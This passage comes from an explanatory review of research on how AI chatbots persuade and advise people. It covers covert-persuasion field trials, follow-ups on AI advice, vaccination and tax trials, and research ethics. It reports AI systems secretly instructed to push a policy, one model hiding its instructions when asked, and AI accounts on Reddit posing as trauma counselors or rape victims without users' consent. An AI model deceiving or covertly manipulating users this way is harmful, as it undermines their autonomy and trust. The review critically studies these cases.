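Timing probably matters too. People answered questions about the overt conversation within minutes of having it, but their last covert mention could have been weeks earlier. In the 24 hours before the survey, 24% of respondents had a conversation that gave the assistant a chance to make a covert mention. In this group, the intention-to-treat effect was 0.099, and the estimate for people reached was 0.14, or about two-fifths of the overt effect. Over a seven-day window, the two figures fall to 0.059 and 0.087. The pattern suggests the effect faded quickly, but Velez and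 colleagues ran this analysis after seeing the data, and people who chat about money the day before a survey may differ from others. The social media effect faded more slowly, from 0.17 to 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after nine.

A fairer comparison would also measure the overt effect after a delay. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later but dropped it because the covert effect was so small. Nobody therefore knows how much of the 0.36 would have lasted a month. Most of it might eventually have faded, as the AI's effect on attitudes did in the follow-up surveys by Hackenburg and colleagues.

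The overt effect may also include a demand effect, in which some participants changed their answers because the chat's purpose was obvious. Participants thought the overt chat was more likely than the chat about autumn to be an attempt to persuade them, by 1.55 standard deviations, and they answered the same three questions just before and after it.

### What the experiment did not measure

The experiment measured people's opinions but not their actions. The experiments on petition signing suggest that effects on the two can differ, so the covert assistant's effect on behavior could be larger or smaller than its effect on opinions.

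Participants were paid weekly to chat, which probably gave the assistant more chances to persuade them than it would get in ordinary use. But the consent form warned them that they might see persuasive information, and people who expect persuasion may be more guarded.

The experiment tested only one issue, basic income, which Velez and colleagues chose because few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up easily. Everyday money and work topics made up 4.5% of conversations on the platform and economic problems 1.8%, compared with 0.7% for the war in Iran, 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. The researchers expect covert persuasion to have even less effect on a more divisive issue. That seems right for abortion but is less clear for an obscure ballot measure, on which people may have no view at all.

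The experiment also tested only one cautious style of persuasion, by instructing an ordinary model to use it. A company could instead train a model to be persuasive, have it choose slanted sources, or let it raise the subject more often. These bolder methods would be easier to notice. Even with the cautious style, users were 0.13 standard deviations more likely to say the assistant was trying to persuade them, and 0.11 standard deviations less inclined to keep using it.

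Velez and colleagues conclude that manipulation has a commercial cost because it can drive users away. Their evidence is participants' answers to a hypothetical question about future use. Participants sent an estimated 4 fewer messages each, but the interval ran from 14.5 fewer to 6.5 more, so the fall was not statistically detectable. Message counts aren't a good test either, because the researchers paid people to keep chatting.

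### Advertising, canvassing and text messages

Campaign researchers have seen the same contrast between surveys and ordinary life. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Survey experiments guarantee the first step by paying participants to receive the message.

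Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. He describes a study of more than 42,000 people in the UK, in which paid conversations with AI models moved opinions by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* puts the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choices at less than one percentage point. The two numbers are in different units, and someone can move 10 points on an opinion scale and still vote the same way. Velez and colleagues also cite 59 experiments on political advertising, which found small effects, and a review of 49 field experiments on campaign contact in general elections, which found minimal ones.

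Chatbots seem to persuade better than advertisements when people give both their attention. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that AI models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. But the advantage seems smaller once a campaign has to pay to reach people. Simon quotes an estimate from earlier work by Chen and colleagues of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with a chatbot, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

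*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a campaign that tried to canvass voters by text message. Only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Even if everyone who replied had moved by 21 percentage points, like the people in the overt conversation about basic income, the average effect across all targeted voters would be only 0.017 × 21, or about 0.4 points. In that case, low exposure would explain nearly all of the shrinkage, whereas it explains little of it for the covert assistant.

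Tadepalli also argues that AI persuasion had no visible effect on the results of the 2026 midterm elections. Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and seeing an AI-generated advertisement is different from having a conversation with a chatbot.

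People may also turn down a political chatbot if they know what it is. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to judge descriptions of campaign outreach. People in both countries found it less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom when it was openly persuasive, and also when it came from an AI. The researchers suggest that this could limit exposure. But willingness to take part, the measure closest to exposure, fell only in the UK and only for persuasive outreach. Describing the campaigner as an AI did not clearly reduce it in either country. Participants were also judging imagined contact, so their answers may not predict who would reply to a real message.

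### How often users bring up politics

A chatbot doesn't need a covert way to bring up a subject if the user raises it. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 5.75% of US conversations in one week of September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues. About 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, 0.74% of conversations concerned the midterms.

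Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* found a lower figure for politics as a whole, about 0.5% of conversations in April and May, because it used a narrower category. Only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, or about 0.015% of all conversations, which is close to Anthropic's figure for voting advice.

These shares rise near elections. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later, and estimated that a primary raised the share of political conversations by about 20%. The general election had a much larger effect. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the share in September.

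A small share of conversations can also involve a large share of people. In the covert group, basic income came up in only 3.4% of conversations but reached 60% of users, because each person had about 65 conversations over the eight weeks. If each of 65 conversations had a 0.51% chance of being about elections, the chance that at least one was would be:

1 − 0.9949⁶⁵ ≈ 0.28

The true share is probably lower than 28%, because some people talk about politics often and others never do. The same formula overestimates how many of the covert group encountered basic income, predicting 89% when the actual figure was 60%. Still, an evaluator who mistook "0.51% of conversations" for "0.51% of users" could underestimate exposure by a large factor.

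### Whether survey experiments overstate the risk

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments likely overstate the persuasive risk that AI poses to democracies. Their evidence supports this for the threat they tested, a company that quietly tells its assistant to push one policy. The 21-point effect of a single paid conversation isn't wrong for conversations like that, but applying it to every user of such an assistant would give a far too high estimate, because most users don't have one.

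The researchers acknowledge that a small effect can still matter when an assistant has many users. One percentage point among ten million users is 100,000 people, although the interval runs from 160,000 people moving the other way to 370,000 moving as intended. The experiment also gave each person arguments against their existing view, so at a national scale some of the movement would cancel out. A company that wanted to win a vote would argue for the same side with everyone. This would avoid the cancellation but waste effort on people who already agreed. Auditors would also have a better chance of catching the company, because they could send the assistant the same questions over time and look for a change in its answers.

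The stronger objection concerns people who ask for advice. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters who have an AI research their ballot and even decide whom to vote for. Anthropic found that users were much more likely to ask for help deciding in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures, where people tend to have weak opinions and little other information. As a reader commented under the Free Systems article, people presumably ask about things they aren't yet sure of, so the answers may affect them more than information they didn't request.

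Neither method in the field experiment tests this. The covert group got brief, unrequested remarks, and the overt group got an argument against something they already believed. The investment experiment by Greubel and colleagues comes closer and suggests that biased advice can have a large effect on people facing an unfamiliar choice.

An AI doesn't always look less persuasive in the real world than in a test. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes two assessments of GPT-4o based on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. When OpenAI had contractors rate the model's arguments, it ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers. When other researchers secretly posted its arguments on the forum, it ranked at about the 98th percentile for changing people's minds. The difference may not come from the setting, because the two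 rankings measure different things and the secret accounts lied about who they were. But the forum's users had asked for arguments, as voters do when they show a chatbot their ballot. A paid conversation may be a better guide to how AI influences such people than eight weeks of passing remarks about basic income.

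## Following people up after they take AI advice

People who act on an AI's advice usually do so days later, when no researcher is watching. To measure the effect of the advice, researchers can randomly assign who talks to the AI, then check some weeks later what everyone has done. The decisions are real and involve people's own money or health rather than a £1 bonus, but researchers have to learn about them from people's memories, official records or website data.

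### Household budgets and inflation

In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) studied what households do about rising prices. Someone who expects higher inflation has a reason to buy a car now, before it costs more. Yet expectations affect spending less than standard economic models predict. Gorodnichenko and Heil suspected that many people don't know what to do about inflation, in which case advice should change how they respond.

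The trial registered as *Information Delivery Formats and Economic Decision-Making* recruited about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. One group learned the actual rate of past inflation. Another talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and their own spending and saving. A third group did both, and the control group did neither. The registered plan was to have 1,250 people in each of two groups and 750 in each of the other two.

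The four groups make it possible to estimate how the conversation changes the link between beliefs and spending. In a simplified form:

Change in spending = a + b·E + c·A + d·(E × A) + error

Here E is expected inflation in percentage points, and A is 1 for people who talked to the AI and 0 for everyone else. Each extra point of expected inflation changes spending by b without the conversation and by b + d with it. For example, if an extra point raises spending by 0.5% without the conversation and 0.2% with it, d is −0.3. Telling a random half of people the true inflation rate matters because people who already expect high inflation may differ in other ways, such as having less money.

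Participants mostly asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally told them to cut back. Gorodnichenko and Heil found that this advice changed how people's expectations affected their planned and actual spending. But the conversation did little to change people's uncertainty about inflation, their explanations for it or their understanding of economic concepts. An evaluator who measured only people's beliefs or understanding would have seen little sign of influence.

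The outcomes differ in how closely they reflect real decisions. Planned spending is an intention, and the windfall that participants divided between assets was imaginary. Actual spending matters most, but Prolific doesn't hold its users' bank records, so the figures most likely come from what participants reported later. Someone who remembers the AI's advice to cut back might underreport their grocery spending.

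In *AI Financial Advice*, a representative sample wrote requests for advice on spending and investing, and the researchers simulated how people's finances would develop over a lifetime if they did what GPT-5.2 recommended. The simulated people built up larger savings, and more of them invested in diversified share funds. This helps to show whether the advice is good, but the study did not test whether people would make the sacrifices needed to follow it. The model also recommended that men and women invest different proportions in stocks. Two-thirds of this difference arose because men and women wrote different prompts, which the study would have missed if it had given every participant the same one.

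### What people say they did with personal advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked people whether they had followed the AI's advice. The 2,302 participants, from a representative British sample, each chose to focus on health, careers or relationships. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. The AI discussed the person's problem in eight versions and their hobbies or interests in the ninth, which was the control.

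Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, a difference of 16 percentage points (interval 10 to 22). Giving the AI access to people's personal details raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%.

The 75.6% may overstate the share of people whose behavior the AI changed. Someone who was already going to see a doctor about a sore knee could truthfully say that they followed the AI's advice to see one. Subtracting the hobby group's 59.5% doesn't solve this, because the hobby chatbot also gave advice, and people may find it easier or harder to follow a tip about a sore knee than one about watercolors. A better question would be one that everyone can answer, such as whether they have seen a doctor in the past two weeks.

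More than 60% of people said they had followed advice even when an AI judge rated it as high-stakes. Luettgau and colleagues worry that people don't adjust their reliance on AI to the possible consequences. This could be true, but participants shaped the conversations, and someone who has already decided to leave their job may well lead the AI to recommend it. Some evidence also suggests that people are more selective. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people were unlikely to adopt moral advice that an AI justified badly.

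The advice did not make people feel better than a chat about hobbies did. Immediately afterwards, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 units lower than the hobby group on a combined measure from ten questionnaires. By the follow-up, the difference was 0.02 units (interval −0.07 to 0.04). People who said they had followed the advice reported larger improvements in well-being than those who had not, but the same was true in the hobby group. Following advice may be good for people whatever it is about, or people who say they followed advice may also tend to say they feel better.

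As the researchers acknowledge, participants may misremember what they did or give the answer they think the study wants. Let f be the share of people who did nothing but say they acted, and m the share of people who acted but say they didn't. If these errors are equally common in both groups, then:

Reported effect = true effect × (1 − f − m)

If 20% of people who did not see a doctor say they did (f), and 10% of people who saw one say they did not (m), a true effect of 10 points would appear as 7. Errors that differ between the groups are worse, because they can make an effect appear where there is none. Suppose that 20% of each group saw a doctor and m is still 10%, but f is 30% among people whom the AI told to go and 20% among everyone else. The reported rates would be 42% and 34%, a difference of 8 points, even though the advice did not change how many people went.

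### How much of an intention reaches behavior

People's stated intention to follow the advice, recorded right after the conversation, strongly predicted whether they later said they had followed it. Evaluators still need the follow-up, because intentions can predict who acts without showing how much an intervention changes behavior.

*Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) provides the standard estimate of how much behavior changes when intentions do. It is a meta-analysis of 47 experiments that succeeded in changing people's intentions. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations and behavior by 0.36, so the effect on behavior was about 55% as large as the effect on intentions. A bias that shifts both groups' answers equally can't explain this gap, because it cancels out when researchers compare the groups.

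The 55% could be somewhat too low. Experiments that happened to overestimate the effect on intentions were more likely to qualify for the analysis, which makes the effect on behavior look smaller by comparison. The figure is also an average over many kinds of behavior, not a conversion rate for any one of them. For the vaccination incentive that Campos-Mercade and colleagues tested, multiplying the effect on stated preferences by 0.55 would have given the wrong sign for the effect on behavior.

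Some of the gap comes from practical obstacles. People forget, the clinic is closed on the day they are free, or the price is higher than they expected. A chatbot that helps with these obstacles could change behavior without making anyone more willing to act. In the petition study by Hackenburg and colleagues, helping people plan when and how to act led to more signatures than giving them information did.

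### Vaccination

Vaccination is well suited to follow-up because a person either gets the injection or doesn't, and the result is usually recorded. But much of the chatbot research has measured attitudes and intentions rather than whether people got vaccinated. *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake* cites a scoping review of 22 studies and a meta-analysis of six, both of which found that chatbots improved attitudes and intentions, and contrasts these findings with the evidence on actual vaccination.

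*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* reports one of the larger trials that went further. The trial took place in Shanghai and Anhui Province, China, in the first half of 2024, and concerned the vaccine against human papillomavirus, which can cause cervical cancer. Most families there have to pay for the vaccine themselves. The researchers randomly assigned 180 school classes, with 2,671 parents of girls aged 12 to 15, to either two weeks with a chatbot based on a large language model or usual care. Assigning whole classes probably helped stop parents in the control group from hearing about the chatbot from friends.

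| Outcome within two weeks | Chatbot | Usual care | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted a health professional about the vaccine | 49.1% | 17.6% | 31.5 points |
| Daughter vaccinated or appointment made | 7.1% | 1.8% | 5.3 points |

The chatbot group's rate of vaccination or booking was about four times the other group's, but that was only about 92 families compared with 25. The effect on consultations was six times as large as the effect on vaccinations and bookings. Even an evaluator who measured behavior could therefore greatly overstate the chatbot's influence by choosing an easier action, such as a consultation.

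Some of the 7.1% may never have had the injection, because parents can cancel appointments. But two weeks is a short time to arrange and pay for a vaccine, and some parents may have booked after that. Clinic records from a few months later would settle both points. The comparison with usual care also does not separate the effect of the conversation from that of a simple reminder that the vaccine exists.

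*A behaviourally informed chatbot increases vaccination rates in Argentina* describes a trial that compared a Covid vaccination chatbot with a one-way message and with a control group, so it could separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of receiving a message. The chatbot increased vaccination more than the message did. The researchers used the health ministry's vaccination register to check whether each person had their next dose within four weeks. The trial ran during the pandemic, so the chatbot was probably scripted rather than a large language model, but the outcome could be measured the same way for either.

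All the participants had already received at least one dose, because the researchers thought the service was unlikely to help people who had refused until then. In Chaco, the province where the trial took place, 83% of people had received a first dose but only 33% had received a booster. The result therefore mostly concerns people who accepted vaccination but hadn't got round to the next dose, and it doesn't show that a chatbot can persuade people who oppose vaccines.

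### Tax appeals and small businesses

Homeowners in Texas pay tax on the value that their county assigns to their home, and they can appeal if they think it is too high. In *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026) recruited 645 households in Dallas County and gave them all access to a website with personalized information. A randomly chosen group could also use an AI chatbot. Access to the chatbot raised the share who filed an appeal without a human agent from 41.4% to 50.5%.

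If the households were evenly split, this 9.1-point effect has a rough 95% interval of 1 to 17 points. About 78% of households with access started a chat, and dividing the effect by that share gives about 12 points for those that chatted. The increase in total appeals may be smaller, because some households that filed for themselves might otherwise have paid an agent to do it.

Because Holz and colleagues gave the control group the same website, the comparison is unusually useful for judging what a chatbot conversation adds to written information about the household's own case. An appeal is also a formal filing, so a county can confirm it without relying on the owner's memory.

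Advice on running a business is harder to evaluate because owners can act on it in hundreds of ways. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports a trial that measured the end result by revenue and profit. The 640 participants ran small businesses in Kenya, such as food stalls, farms and car washes. Half could ask a GPT-4 adviser for help through WhatsApp. The others received a standard business guide, according to the Innovation Growth Lab. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the trial ran from May to November 2023, and 80% of the owners had never used generative AI.

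AI advice had no statistically significant effect on average performance. But owners whose businesses were already doing well improved by just over 15%, while those whose businesses were doing badly did about 8% worse. The gap between the two effects was 0.27 standard deviations. Strong and weak performers asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which suggestions they picked and how they carried them out. An evaluator who read only the chat logs would therefore have had no reason to expect different results.

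The adviser could therefore have influenced owners even if the average effect on profit was near zero. Profit measures how well decisions turned out, and advice could change what every owner did while helping half of them and hurting the rest. To measure influence itself, researchers would also need to record decisions, such as whether owners changed their prices or bought new equipment. The profit data are probably noisy too, since very small businesses often have no formal accounts and researchers usually have to ask the owner. Splitting the sample in two makes the estimates even less certain, and researchers should check whether the 8% loss recurs with a newer model before anyone relies on it.

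### Three sources of outcome data

| Source | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report, as in the personal-advice study | Private decisions that nobody else records, such as raising a problem with a partner | People forget, try to please or don't come back |
| Administrative or transaction records, as in the Argentine vaccination trial | Formal actions with a date, such as an injection, a tax appeal or a trade | Actions outside the record are missing |
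| Platform logs, such as a shop's record of visits and sales | Quick, frequent actions by very large numbers of people | They stop at the edge of the platform |

Records can be incomplete. A register may miss someone vaccinated in another country, and a brokerage can't see what its customers buy elsewhere. Gaps that are equally common in both groups shrink the measured effect, as evenly spread memory errors do. Records become misleading if the advice changes where people act. For example, if a chatbot sends people to a private clinic that doesn't report to the register, the chatbot could appear to reduce vaccination.

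The trading records Baldinger used were especially helpful because the investment platform's assistant could plausibly have had opposite effects. Baldinger points out that it might teach people to diversify, make them more confident in picking individual stocks, or just agree with whatever they already planned. People whose plans the assistant had only agreed with might still have said in a survey that they followed the AI's advice.

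Platforms can also run very large experiments because they record the outcome anyway, so nobody has to remember a purchase or answer a second survey. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Firm Productivity*, randomly added generative AI to seven parts of an online retail platform used by millions of people. The effects on sales ranged from nothing to 16.3%. But some of the extra sales may have been purchases that customers would otherwise have made at other shops.

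A shop's own logs may also fail to show that an AI was involved. *Straight to the Product* (Ai, 2026) linked people's conversations with AI assistants to their later browsing at twenty large online retailers. Among people who had not visited the shop in the past week, visits to the product the assistant named rose from 0.02 to 2.07 per 100 answers within a day. But 89% of visits carried no sign that the person had followed the assistant's link, and 54% came after a web search, so the shop would have credited many of these visits to the search engine.

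Ai proposes comparing shopping assistants by the share of their answers that lead to a visit. This measure is inexpensive to collect and records what people do, but it doesn't show how much the assistant changed their plans. The researchers did not randomize the answers, and someone who asks about a particular kettle may have been about to look it up anyway. Visits also don't always end in a purchase, and only about 2 of every 100 answers led to a visit within a day.

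### When people don't come back

Random assignment makes two groups comparable at the start of a study, but the people who answer a follow-up survey may not be comparable if different kinds of people drop out of each group.

Suppose an AI gives 100 people career advice while another 100 chat about gardening, and 40 people in each group apply for a job in the following month, so the advice has had no effect. But 30 of the people who got advice and didn't apply feel embarrassed and ignore the follow-up survey. Among the 70 who answer, 40 have applied, or 57%. Everyone in the gardening group answers, so its rate is 40%. The researchers would report an effect of 17 percentage points.

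Drop-out can also hide an effect. Suppose instead that the advice raises the number of applicants from 40 to 55, but 25 of the 55 are too busy with interviews to answer the survey. The survey results then show 30 applicants among the 75 people who answer, which is 40%, the same as in the gardening group.

Researchers usually check whether equal shares of each group dropped out, which is useful but not sufficient. If the advice group loses 20 people who did nothing and the gardening group loses 20 who applied for jobs, the drop-out rates match but the comparison is still biased. Comparing the ages or incomes of those who left can help, but it doesn't show what they did after the conversation.

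A stricter approach is to calculate how far the missing people could change the result. In the study by Luettgau and colleagues, about 5% of people did not return, with no sign of a difference between groups. Suppose that exactly 5% were missing from each. In the worst case for the AI's effect, all the missing people in the advice group had ignored the advice and all those in the hobby group had followed theirs:

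Advice group = 0.95 × 75.6% = 71.8%

Hobby group = 0.95 × 59.5% + 5% = 61.5%

The difference would fall from 16 points to 10, or rise to 20 in the opposite case. Drop-out therefore can't account for all of the difference in what people reported, though this calculation doesn't show whether their reports were true. If 30% were missing from each group, the range would be −19 to 41 points, and the survey alone could not show whether the effect was positive or negative.

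Such extreme cases are unlikely, so researchers often assume that people who dropped out resemble those of the same age, income and starting opinions who stayed. This gives a narrower range, but the assumption fails in both career examples, where people dropped out because of what they had or hadn't done. Measuring the outcome without needing a reply is more reliable. Argentina's vaccination register, for example, could show whether someone had been vaccinated even if they never answered the chatbot's first message.

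## What research ethics allows and what it rules out

Researchers could use pharmacy records to check whether a chatbot had talked people out of taking their medicine, but no responsible ethics committee would let them run an experiment that tried this on patients. People worry about AI influence mainly because of decisions like this one, but researchers may not cause serious harm in order to measure it. Akbulut and colleagues call inducing real harm in an experiment indefensible, so the losses in their study only seemed real.

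### The Belmont principles and the Common Rule

They cite the Belmont Report, which a US national commission published in 1979, after the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. It sets out three principles:

- Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves whether to take part, and protecting those who can't fully do so.
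- Beneficence means avoiding harm and weighing the remaining risks against the benefits.
- Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly, for example by not testing a risky chatbot only on people who badly need the fee.

The report also lets researchers withhold information from participants if the study requires doing so, the hidden risks are no more than minimal, and there is a plan to explain everything afterwards (called debriefing) where appropriate.

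American regulators turned these principles into the Common Rule in 1991. The 2018 version is in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). An institutional review board must approve any study that isn't exempt. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires the board to have at least five members, including one who isn't a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. The board checks that the researchers have minimized the risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits and the importance of the knowledge the study could produce.

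Under the rule, review boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings as risks of the research. Suppose an experiment finds the most effective way for a chatbot to get money from lonely people. The board has to consider the risk to the participants, but it should not count the risk that a fraudster will use the result.

Risk is "minimal" if it is no greater than the risks people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine examinations. This standard is awkward to apply to AI influence because daily life already includes advertising and chatbots. A researcher can reasonably argue that another persuasive conversation about a £1 donation adds no unusual risk. The argument is much weaker for a chatbot that encourages someone with a gambling problem to place a bet.

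A board can also waive informed consent if the risk is minimal, the study would be impractical without the waiver, and the waiver doesn't harm people's rights or welfare. Researchers should then tell people about the study afterwards whenever appropriate. A waiver can let researchers study people who don't know they are in an experiment, such as the recipients of a charity's letters.

### The exemption for benign interventions

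Many chatbot experiments may not need full review, because the Common Rule exempts "benign behavioral interventions" on adults who agree to them in advance. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to do lasting harm. The researchers must also have no reason to expect that participants will find it offensive or embarrassing, and the study must meet a privacy condition. One of the examples in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) is deciding how to divide a nominal amount of cash between oneself and someone else, which is the dictator game. A ten-minute chat followed by a decision about a £1 bonus is very similar.

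If researchers mislead participants about the study's nature or purpose, the exemption applies only when participants have agreed in advance to be misled or kept unaware. A consent form can obtain this agreement without revealing the deception by saying that the researchers will explain some aspects of the study only at the end.

A federal advisory committee recommended how to interpret the exemption (HHS, 2017). Its advice is not law, but it includes worked examples.

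| Study | Exempt? | Committee's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Diners agree to a study with undisclosed details, and some see a suggested tip | Yes | It is brief and harmless, and they agreed to the deception |
| Students agree to a study with undisclosed details, and a fake online date rejects them | No | Many would feel ashamed or humiliated |
| Nursing home patients agree to have music in their rooms every night | No | It is harmless but not brief |
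| Members of a health club agree to wear a fitness tracker | No | A device supplies the data, not the participant's answers |

The committee takes "brief" to mean a few minutes to a few hours, all on one day. Researchers can collect data for longer, so a survey two weeks after a single chat would not rule out the exemption. Using bank or vaccination records might rule it out, because they are not the participant's own answers. Another exemption covers some uses of existing records, and a study that doesn't qualify for any exemption can still go ahead if a board approves it.

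### Changes since 2025

The rule's text has stayed the same, but the bodies that advise on it and oversee it have changed. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) reported in April that the advisory committee's March meeting had not taken place and that the committee's website listed no others. In July the government dismissed Molly Klote, who had spent six months as director of the federal office that oversees human research. *Klote’s Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to ‘Fix’ OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) reports that she had just arranged funding for a study of parts of the rule's 2018 version.

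HHS may be about to make a larger change. The newsletter *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026) describes an official notice that HHS plans to loosen the Common Rule, including what counts as undue influence on vulnerable people. Another newsletter, *Do you trust the Trump regime to rewrite the ethical standards* (butterchurn and Adaptive Arachnid, 2026), reports that the plan would let more studies bypass review. Both newsletters oppose the administration. The notice does not itself change the rule, but an evaluator starting a study should check the current text.

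### Companies outside the rule

The Common Rule covers research that federal agencies conduct, fund or regulate, so it usually doesn't cover a company that tests its own chatbot with its own money. HHS once considered extending the rule to every study at any US institution that receives some federal money for human research, but the current text doesn't do this. The change would also have left out companies without such funding.

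Companies must still follow privacy and consumer protection laws, and Maryland requires all human research in the state to follow the federal standards. Academic journals usually ask how researchers obtained consent, but a company that never publishes its results has less reason to seek outside review, and the public is less likely to hear about its experiments.

### Facebook's emotional contagion study

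In January 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week without telling them. It showed one group fewer posts containing positive words and another group fewer posts containing negative words. Adam Kramer of Facebook and the academics Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*.

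People who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and the other group did the reverse. The largest change was about one word in a thousand. The researchers counted words and did not ask people how they felt, so the study is weak evidence that their moods changed.

The paper said that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data use policy. Journalists then found that Facebook had added "research" to the policy's list of uses four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, had decided that its ethics board did not need to review the study because Facebook had run it independently and Cornell's researchers had access only to the results.

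After a public outcry, Kramer apologized for how the paper described the research and for any anxiety it had caused. The journal did not retract the paper but published an expression of concern. It accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but said the company's methods might not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out. In October 2014 Facebook announced stricter internal review for research on sensitive matters such as emotions.

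The legal scholar Michelle Meyer defended experiments of this kind, arguing that Facebook's software was already choosing which posts people saw and nobody knew whether the usual mix was good for them. This is a good argument that the added risk was small, but it doesn't explain why Facebook never told the people affected, which it could have done afterwards without spoiling the results. In later experiments, Meyer and colleagues found that people often object to randomly comparing two policies even when they would accept either one imposed on everyone.

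### AI accounts on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, although the forum's rules required users to disclose AI-generated text.

In some comments, the AI claimed an invented identity, such as a male rape victim, a trauma counselor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In one version of the experiment, a second model guessed each poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, so that the AI could tailor its argument. In their instructions, the researchers falsely told the models that the users had consented.

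The university's ethics committee considered the project in 2024 and called it exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. This advice was not binding. According to the forum's moderators, the researchers switched from arguments based on general values to personalized ones without consulting the committee again.

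The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after collecting the data. The moderators complained to the university, asked it to prevent publication, and told the forum's users in April 2025. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first declined to block publication because it considered the findings important and the risks minimal. The researchers said that they had checked every comment for harmful content before posting it, and that asking for consent would have made the study unworkable. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment deeply wrong, morally and legally, and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university said its committee would review such projects more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

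The researchers reported in their draft that the AI changed people's minds three to six times as often as human commenters did. But they had not randomly assigned posters to receive human or AI replies, and a false claim to be a trauma counselor could persuade people regardless of the AI's arguments.

The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had used posts from the same forum without experimenting on the forum's users. OpenAI had contractors rate the arguments, which deceived nobody but couldn't show whether the people who wrote the posts would have changed their minds.

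### Two studies with consent and review

| Study | What people had agreed to | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2012 | Facebook's general terms | Cornell decided its board did not need to review it |
| Zurich, 2024–2025 | Nothing | A university committee gave non-binding advice |
| Velez and colleagues | A study that might expose them to persuasive information | Yale and Columbia deemed it exempt |
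| Akbulut and colleagues | A paid study, with the deception revealed at the end | An internal Google DeepMind committee |

In the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues, all participants knew they were in a study, and software immediately alerted the researchers to sensitive or unsafe conversations. Arguing about basic income was also much less likely to hurt anyone than posing as a rape victim.

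The exemption is still puzzling if the boards relied on the category for benign interventions, because that category requires the intervention to be brief. Eight weeks is too long under the advisory committee's reading, which excluded even background music. But the trial's ethics statement doesn't name the category, and the committee's advice was never binding. Universities can also set their own policies for studies without federal money, such as this privately funded trial.

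Agreeing to see "persuasive information" is also weaker consent than agreeing to use an assistant with a secret goal. In simulated conversations before the trial, one of the two models did not reveal its instructions when asked about them. A participant could reasonably have expected political messages without suspecting the assistant that was helping with their taxes.

Google DeepMind's committee is internal, but independent academics chair it. Being internal doesn't disqualify it, since university boards are internal too. It differs from a board under the Common Rule, which has published criteria, must keep records for at least three years, and has legal authority to stop a study. A company can give its own committee the same powers but can usually revoke them.

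Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation always does some harm by undermining a person's ability to reason, even if the person never acts on it. By that definition, their own study harmed participants by instructing Gemini to manipulate them, although nobody lost money to a fake fund. The study is easier to defend by arguing that this harm was small and the knowledge valuable than by arguing that it caused no harm. Review boards weigh harm against the value of the knowledge in the same way under the Common Rule.

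### What harmless substitutes do to the evidence

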